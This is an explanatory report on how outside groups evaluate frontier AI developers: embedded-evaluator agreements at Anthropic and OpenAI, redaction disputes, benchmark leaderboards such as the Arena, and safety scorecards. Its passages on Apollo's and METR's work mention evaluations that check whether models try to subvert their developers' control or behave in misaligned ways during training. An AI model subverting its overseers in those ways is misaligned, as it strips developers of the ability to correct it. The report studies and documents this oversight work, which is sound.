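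OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-like access on the same day as Amodei's essay. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving evaluators much less than employee-like access, and the difference later mattered at OpenAI.

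Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, and Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports, though it had still held one over METR's review of its misalignment argument that month. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture, whose work Anthropic funds, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

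A month later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets some terms for all four. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The individual agreements differ considerably.

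| Evaluator and host | What it examines | People and time | Limits on publishing | What it will tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, using internal tools and systems | Six people, ongoing | Narrow redactions, no veto | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months | Redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; possible delay | How redactions affected its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |
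| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a monitoring test to follow | A first phase limited to that run | Redactions and possible delay | Its findings, published independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | Redactions, possible delay, and no results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |
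| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | A team of interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | Redactions and possible delay | Selected findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The reinforcement learning in METR's row is training that rewards a model for good results. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and can sample versions of the model from different stages of training.

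According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will examine at least one internal-only model but publish findings only about released ones. This is a serious restriction, since a model can do harm inside a company long before its release, which is largely why Apollo and others want evaluators there. If the worst problem appears only in the internal model, the public will not learn of it, although the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

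The Transluce agreement is better on disputes. OpenAI decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee. OpenAI also has to approve individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible reasons, though a company could use them to keep out someone it finds difficult.

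*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo on an unusual rule it accepted: it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one engineer, but it also gives the company a say over testimony that may contradict its official account. METR reported that Anthropic employees disagreed about what was speeding up their research. Under Apollo's terms, METR would probably have needed Anthropic's attestation to publish that.

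### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

OpenAI presented the four agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible. He welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily. But he argues that they fall short of what Altman promised in September, and he takes OpenAI's silence about that promise as a sign that the company is retreating from it. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

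Two of the four evaluators have supplied evidence for his view. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access "is not comparable to" employee-like access. Apollo Research sounded pleased when it announced its pilot on November 16. It treated "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of the deal. By December 4 it was complaining in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI had confined the work to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

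These statements carry weight because the evaluators depend on OpenAI's cooperation and have reasons to be polite about it. In OpenAI's defence, these are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, and METR's access at Anthropic also grew over several reviews. OpenAI offers more outside groups a place inside than Anthropic has so far. But it has not yet done what Altman said it would, on any ordinary reading of "employee-like".

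A narrow scope also limits what an evaluator can conclude. Apollo's pilot covers one part of one OpenAI training run. Under Apollo's standard, a single attempt at subversion found there would disprove a claim, but even many clean results could not show that the rest of OpenAI's models behave well.

Evaluators also have to decide what to assume about anything they could not see. Shlegeris points out that if they make their best guess, a company that is doing surprisingly badly gains by staying silent, but if they assume the worst, their reports become inaccurate and company employees who know better stop believing them. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard, once rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little about it, which made the scorecard less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. An embedded evaluator would probably do better to publish its best guess with a list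 of the requests the company refused, because the list puts some pressure on the company without distorting the estimate.

### Measured against the Evaluator Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September sets minimum conditions for arrangements like these, including several evaluators at each developer, freedom to disagree in public, and no other significant business between evaluator and developer. OpenAI does well on the number of evaluators. Anthropic also has several, but only METR has announced access close to an employee's, so the others may not see enough to contradict METR. METR and Transluce take no payment from the developers they examine, though Transluce accepts computing, devices and temporary workspace from OpenAI and could hardly do the work without them.

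Goodfire is a harder case because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. To Mowshowitz, this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Declining is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Its work may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public should treat it as outside help with safety research and look to the other three for something closer to an audit.

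The forum has also published a standard called AEF-1 for recording the conditions under which an evaluator worked. Transluce will use it in its final report. If all five teams did the same, readers could compare the restrictions without piecing them together from separate announcements.

### METR's report on AI-accelerated research

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on November 5, was the first substantial test of these terms. The fieldwork began in August, before the September pledges. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) noted that Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that most information about AI's risks had come from the companies themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's main public measurement implied that the past year had brought roughly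 as much progress as two earlier years.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It did both at the top of the report, writing that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

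So much was redacted that simply noting the redactions would have told readers little, so METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described the remaining significant redactions where they occurred in the text, though it warned that some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been redacted. It did the same on a smaller scale in its accompanying review of Anthropic's August risk report.

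This lets readers see how much they are missing but not check the reasoning. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure about it. This evidence required the most judgement, yet outside scientists cannot find out whether they would have interpreted it differently. The report falls well short of Cotra's standard, even though METR disclosed about as much as its agreement allowed.

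Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, especially here, because a report on what makes research faster is bound to contain details competitors would want, such as how the company uses computing power or what it expects from its next model. A report on whether staff answer alarms would contain much less of that. The share of evidence Anthropic removed here is therefore a poor guide to how much readers will lose from other assessments.

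The same information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so its safety argument and its commercial interest both favour withholding it. Readers cannot tell which of them led to a particular redaction. The company could help by labelling each redaction with its reason, as governments often do when they release documents.

### The dispute with a parliamentary committee

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report and asked for the full version. Anthropic refused. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), its head of UK and Ireland broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. White also conceded that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify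 METR's work", and described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne answered the same day, December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

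His second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, because a confidential copy would not speed up other developers unless somebody leaked it. A leak is a real risk, and members of Parliament may not have the technical background to judge the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has that background, and Anthropic already works with it on the security of its models. The institute could read the unredacted report and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. Transluce's agreement gives its full findings to a reader of this kind, but that reader is a committee of OpenAI's own foundation, and an outside reader would be more convincing.

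### Whether evaluators can afford to be blunt

Access can make an evaluator cautious in much the same way as a fee, because a group whose work depends on seeing inside a company has something to lose if the company stops inviting it. Gyges makes the strongest version of this charge against METR, concluding that it is not independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

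Part of Gyges's evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. He thinks this disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the accountants' rules.

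He is right about authority. Anthropic chose METR, set the terms and can end them, and no law prevents this. He is also partly right about staff, since six people cannot watch a whole frontier developer. The social ties are harder to judge. Few people know enough to do this work, and many of them have worked or studied together, so a strict ban on friendships would leave developers with very few evaluators to invite. Requiring evaluators to declare close relationships and stay out of work that involves them would exclude far fewer people.

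METR's record partly answers the charge. When METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, it advised the public to read its original review, written before Anthropic revised the report, so that the company could not erase the criticism by fixing the text. Anthropic gave METR more access over the following months, and METR then contradicted the company about its early-warning threshold.

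A subordinate does not usually behave that way. But METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the current risk was low, so it has not yet had to tell the public that one of Anthropic's models is too dangerous to use, which is the finding a developer would most dislike. Nobody knows whether METR would keep its access if it did.

A reader of Shlegeris's post compared the same bind to that of someone whose sibling confides in them and then does something seriously wrong. They can tell their parents, after which the sibling will stop confiding in them, or stay quiet and be complicit. Shlegeris replied that he found the tension "pretty concerning", but that Redwood mostly avoids it because it depends little on official relationships with developers, and losing them would be a setback but would not threaten the organisation's existence.

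Redwood's position suggests that groups without inside access can act as a safeguard, because they can freely criticise both a developer and its embedded evaluators. But they need published evidence to do this well. Heavy redaction is therefore more damaging than it looks from a single report, because it also makes it harder for outsiders to catch a timid evaluator.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

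Embedded evaluators rely on employees being willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced its four agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts of the firings in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the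 dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The dismissals do not show that OpenAI punished anyone for revealing a danger, because the two sides disagree about what happened and outsiders have not seen the evidence that would settle it. A company can have good reasons to fire someone who mishandles secrets, even someone who works on safety. The episode also does not show that METR did anything wrong.

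The OpenAI case shows that an employee's contact with an outside evaluator can become part of a dispute that ends in dismissal. Other employees will have noticed, and they may now say less to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An evaluator would find that loss hard to measure because, unlike a redaction, an employee's decision not to speak leaves no record. OpenAI could reduce the loss by publishing a rule on what staff may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. Without such a rule, an engineer who sees a problem has to guess whether it is safe to tell the evaluator.

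## Public score tables built from tests

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it without signing an agreement. They pay for API access, run the same tests on many models, and publish the scores in a table. The developer has no chance to redact anything. But the table's operator makes many choices that affect the ranking, and some operators sell services to the companies they rank.

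### From test results to a ranking

One widely quoted table is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests.

| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Runs of each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Works on long business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Runs office workflows across several apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
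| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode | Changes open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Works at a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific work at a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt | Solves research problems in physics | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts without inventing any | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
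| HLE-Diamond | Answers hard academic questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The operator of a public score table mostly selects tests that others designed. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses AutomationBench from the software company Zapier and GDP.pdf from Surge AI, though it built AA-Briefcase itself.

The operator then fixes the settings, such as the prompt, the length limit on answers and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It also has to handle failed requests. Artificial Analysis retries them up to 30 times and doesn't publish results that persistent failures have distorted. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and got different scores, partly because some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. The problem was worse for newer models, which readers most want to know about.

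The weights reflect a judgement about what matters. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode raises the index by 1.5 points, while the same gain on AutomationBench raises it by half a point, so a developer that wants to rank higher has more reason to work on FrontierCode.

Some tests need a grader, and for AA-Briefcase Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, companies whose models it also ranks. Using graders from three companies limits the advantage any one of them gets if its model gives higher scores to answers in its own style. This helps Meta or Moonshot less, because neither has a model on the panel.

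Small tests also make the index less precise than it looks, because a different set of equally good tasks would have given a different score. For a model that gets about half of everything right, the eight tests other than AA-Briefcase contribute a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The error in comparing two models is smaller, since both attempt the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better. Claude Fable 5 led by that much in July 2026, under an earlier version of the index.

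### Replacing a test

Operators retire a test when the best AI models score too high on it. In many statistical models of test scores, a score s rises with ability along an S-shaped curve whose slope is proportional to s(1 − s). That product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. A one-point error in the score therefore produces an error in estimated ability about five times as large at 95% as at 50%.

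In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this reason. It also doubled the weight on tests with private questions or answers, to 40%, to make the index harder to game. The drawback, as with METR's private tasks, is that outsiders can't check the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises this problem about private evaluators generally.

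Each change can shift the scores of models that have not changed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 under version 4.0 in May, according to LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a Chinese copy of the table. By July, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it at 56 under version 4.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that new grading models and an updated test raised scores slightly in August. A reader who compared May and July scores without checking the version could have concluded that models had got worse.

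Epoch AI handles turnover differently, by estimating the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to *Included benchmarks*. The index can compare an old model with a new one that was never given the same test, provided other models link the two.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows what happens when each developer runs a benchmark its own way. It has 500 tasks, each a real fault in open-source Python software. The model edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. Developers used the same name for quite different procedures:

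| Model | Tasks | Runs averaged | Tools and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 | 4 | OpenAI's own setup |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Not known | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | No planning tool, reasoning apparently off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and submit tool |

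Developers left out tasks mainly because the software would not run reliably on their computers. Suppose a developer reports a score s on m of the 500 tasks. If the model would have failed all the missing tasks, its full score is s × m/500. If it would have solved them all, the full score is (s × m + 500 − m)/500. For a reported score of 80%, the possible range is:

| Tasks run | Lowest full score | Highest full score | Width |
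|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 4.6 points |
| 484 | 77.4% | 80.6% | 3.2 points |
| 489 | 78.2% | 80.4% | 2.2 points |

A model with 80% on 477 tasks could thus be better or worse than one with 78% on all 500.

These are extremes, and the real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI runs 484 of the tasks and excludes 16. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on the full set in another operator's table, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calculates that it would have scored 59.8% without those 16. Models had solved 11 of the excluded tasks at least once, so not all of them are impossible.

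The number of runs also matters less than it seems. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, averaging four runs gives a standard error of 0.5 points, and averaging 25 gives 0.2. In both cases, the standard error of about 1.8 points from having only 500 tasks remains.

The scaffold around the model affects scores the most. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores from two developers who use different scaffolds are therefore hard to compare, even if both ran all 500 tasks honestly.

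An operator that tests every model can give them all the same scaffold, as SWE-bench's makers do in its "Bash Only" table. This makes the comparison fairer but may understate the ability of a model that works best with its developer's own tools. The operator's scaffold also becomes outdated. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and its main chart now leaves out the older results.

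Developers don't seem to inflate their scores routinely. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores they reported with its own runs and found that most matched closely. One exception was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI got 55%, with an error of three points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify them, because testers often don't publish their prompts. The main reason to have one operator test every model is therefore to make scores comparable, rather than to catch developers who inflate them.

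By early 2026 OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified. Its staff said that models had seen some of the public code in training and that some tests rejected correct repairs, according to Web Directions' *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. OpenAI moved to a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, for which Scale AI runs a standard table. But Morph found that in mid-September the table's public set had no entry for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or several other new models. Readers had only the developers' figures for these models, or none, so a common operator helps little if it adds the newest models months late.

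### Testing before the release

A proposal posted in May 2026 addresses this delay. Its author had written OpenAI's own account of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, and wants outside bodies to run every benchmark score that a developer quotes at a model's release. The process would go like this:

- At least a week before release, the developer gives the outside body access to the model through an API.
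- The developer says which tests it wants.
- The outside body runs them with a standard setup. If the developer wants its own tools used as well, the body reports both scores.
- The body publishes the results on release day, having committed to do so beforehand.

Ideally, the testers would be nonprofits funded by developers, governments and outside donors. No single funder should be indispensable, and AI companies should hold no seats on the nonprofits' boards. Until such nonprofits exist, developers could agree on shared methods and publish a joint report.

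This would fix most of the problems with SWE-bench Verified. The mixed funding is also better than a fee from one client. But a week is tight. METR's time-horizon measurements usually take one to two weeks, and a late software fault could leave the tester choosing between a rushed score and none.

The larger weakness is that the developer still picks the tests. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that CAISI, the American government's evaluator, found DeepSeek's model competitive on benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but weaker on a held-out set CAISI had committed to in advance. An outside body could have confirmed every score DeepSeek chose to report and still left readers with too favourable a picture. A short compulsory list of tests, chosen by the outside body, would help more than accurate scores on tests the developer prefers.

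The tester must also know that the model it receives is the one customers will get. According to the proposal, the two should be "extremely similar", but this is difficult to check. Rerunning a random sample of the tests through an ordinary customer account after release would be an easy way to partly check it.

### The comparison with Euro NCAP

The proposal's main precedent is Euro NCAP, the European programme that crashes new cars and rates them in stars. When it published its first results in February 1997, carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, then the maximum, but Volvo's S40 earned four that July. Manufacturers later began advertising their ratings, though taking part is voluntary.

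Euro NCAP's record supports several parts of the proposal. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups run it, and carmakers are not members. Carmakers pay for many of the tests but don't set the protocol or decide the star ratings. A score can therefore be credible when industry pays for the tests, provided the payer has no control over the method.

Euro NCAP also updates its tests and acknowledges that results under different rules aren't comparable. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005. Fiat was still selling much the same car in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again under the newer rules and gave it zero stars. Each rating includes its year, so buyers can tell which rules applied. The version number on an AI index also shows which rules applied, though people often quote the score without it.

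The comparison is weaker in other respects. Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer and test it without the maker's consent, but an AI tester needs the developer's help to get an unreleased model. A car also stays the same after it leaves the factory, while a developer can alter a model or its filters the day after the test. And European law requires new types of car to pass basic crash tests, so a maker that refuses to cooperate with Euro NCAP still has to meet a minimum standard.

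The incentives also differ. In Euro NCAP's ratings, more stars mean a safer car, and carmakers want more stars. AI developers likewise want high scores for programming. But a high score on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon shows that the model is dangerous, so a developer may prefer a tester who doesn't try hard to get one. Publicity alone will not make that developer want a rigorous test, so the Euro NCAP model suits ordinary capability scores much better than tests of dangerous abilities.

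### Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that has been funded mainly by philanthropy, with some paid work. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores for others from the benchmark makers' tables, noting where each score came from. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to AI models, gave Epoch free credits for its experiments on hosting companies, which Epoch disclosed in its article on the experiments.

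Epoch's best-known conflict of interest concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems it released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only on December 20, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Earlier models had scored around 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

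Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and should have negotiated harder over its contract, which had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later published the terms and withheld the solutions to about 50 of the 300 original problems, so it could compare a model's results on those problems with its results on the ones whose solutions OpenAI had.

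In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have given its version more computing time and used a different selection of problems. The episode damaged Epoch's credibility because readers had judged the first score without knowing who had paid for the test. Yet Epoch published the lower score, which was awkward for its funder.

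Artificial Analysis publishes its main tables for free and makes money by selling subscriptions to companies choosing AI systems and private benchmarking to AI developers, according to Summify's summary of an interview with its founders. Some of its customers therefore appear in its rankings. Its early investors included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*. Both went to work for Meta's AI division in 2025, and Meta was the third-ranked developer in the index in September 2026.

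Nothing suggests that these ties have changed a score, and the company publishes its prompts and weights, which limits what it could do unnoticed. It also uses "mystery shopper" tests, according to PulseAugur's *Artificial Analysis leads independent LLM benchmarking with unbiased evals*. These stop developers from cheating by giving the tester a better model than their customers get, as long as developers can't tell which requests come from the tester. Readers have less protection against a biased choice of tests or weights, where a small change could favour a paying customer and still look reasonable.

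### The Arena and its private tests

The Arena, which students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On its usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

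P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A 100-point lead means A wins 64% of the time, ignoring ties, and a 17-point lead means 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the Arena let some developers test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

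Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies and had its own models on the Arena. They disclosed this and said their poor experience with the Arena had prompted the study.

Picking the best of several results inflates a score even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If each rating has a standard error of ten points, the better of two identical versions will score about six points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, it got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

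LMArena, as the Arena was then called, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated the gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the error ranges of the two identical submissions overlapped.

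The Arena was right about the overlap. A gap of 17 points could easily be due to chance, but that means a difference of four places in the ranking can be due to chance too. The Arena was also right that the study's largest estimate, a gain of about 100 points, depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

But new votes remove only the effect of luck. Versions also differ in real ways, and a developer can choose the one that Arena voters like best even if another gives more accurate answers. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had looked good in internal tests, and the two ratings differed by 38 points. The Arena replied that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true if the developer's customers need what voters prefer, but a hospital or a bank may want something else.

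The study made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Private results go to the developer, which can withdraw a version during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No stated limit beyond the system's capacity |
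| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models most often where the ratings are least certain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

When the study appeared, nothing guaranteed that a model on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use. The Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and the Arena removes the score if the released model differs.

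The Arena's finances have changed more than its policy. It started selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025, months after the study by Singh and colleagues, so those sales cannot explain the practices the study described. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. According to The Information, its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The Arena ranks models from all four. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised the money in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The two lead investors were Lightspeed, which had earlier backed Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures, which had earlier backed OpenAI.

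The Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its calculations and could notice a biased formula fairly easily. Money is more likely to influence the rules on private testing. Customers pay by usage, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), so a strict limit on private versions could cost the Arena revenue if those tests are part of what it sells. The Arena could keep the tests and still help readers by printing next to each published score how many private versions the developer had tried.

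## Public grades for company safety practices

Test scores show how well a model did on a set of tasks. They reveal little about how its developer operates, such as whether employees can safely report a danger or who can stop a release. Several organisations therefore grade the companies themselves. The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition was published in July 2026.

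### How documents become a letter grade

The institute first chooses which companies to grade. For the 2026 edition, it considered the Arena's leaderboard on April 11, whether each company was still investing in frontier models, and where each was based, because it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine, including the French developer Mistral, which had no grade in the previous edition.

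The institute then sets the indicators, the specific practices that reviewers will judge. One indicator is whether a company pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. The 37 indicators fall into six domains. The institute kept 35 from the previous edition so that readers could follow a company over time, and added one on serious safety incidents and one on military use.

Staff supplement the companies' own documents with news reports and a survey of about 35 questions, 16 of which concern whistleblowing. Most questions are multiple choice. Companies may skip any question, and the institute publishes their answers in full. Staff compile the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain, with all the companies side by side. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, possibly because their government has different expectations, so the sheets also include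 explanations of Chinese laws and draft standards.

The seven outside reviewers then received the sheets. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager of Oxford, who also worked on the memo about who should build which tests. Each reviewer graded only domains in their own field, using a guide to what each letter means. For an A in information sharing, a company must publish detailed, verifiable information and publicly argue for stronger safety standards, while a company that withholds or distorts safety information gets an F. Companies are not graded relative to each other, so all of them could fail. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

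The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
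| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

The institute appears to round down when it converts overall scores to letters, which makes the letters harsher than they look. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ (2.3), though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades and turn xAI's F into a D-. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, although one passage of the index gives it a C+. The numbers are therefore a better basis for comparing companies than the letters.

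Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, and reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within its domain. If they weighted indicators evenly, each of the four governance indicators would count for 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing for 1.7%. The way the institute groups indicators therefore affects the overall score, even though it sets no weights for them.

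Companies can answer the survey before the grading, but the institute's published method includes no step for contesting a draft grade. A company that finds a factual mistake has to wait for the next edition for a correction. Letting companies reply to draft grades would catch such mistakes, though it would also let them argue for a higher grade. The institute could limit that by publishing the replies.

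It also keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential. This protects them from pressure, but readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose a C or that some chose an A and others an F. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names, would show how much the reviewers disagreed.

### What the other scorecards measure

SaferAI grades only companies' published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues adapted SaferAI's criteria from risk management in other high-risk industries and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. A score of 0% means that a framework does not mention a principle, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In July 2025 Anthropic scored highest, with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%.

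Zach Stein-Perlman made AI Lab Watch by himself. He listed actions that companies could take to prevent extreme risks and gave each company a percentage in each category. When he announced a new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing. A reader replied that the numbers were guesswork and asked what a score of 37% would mean. The question is fair because a percentage looks like a measurement, so it is less obviously someone's opinion than a grade like C+.

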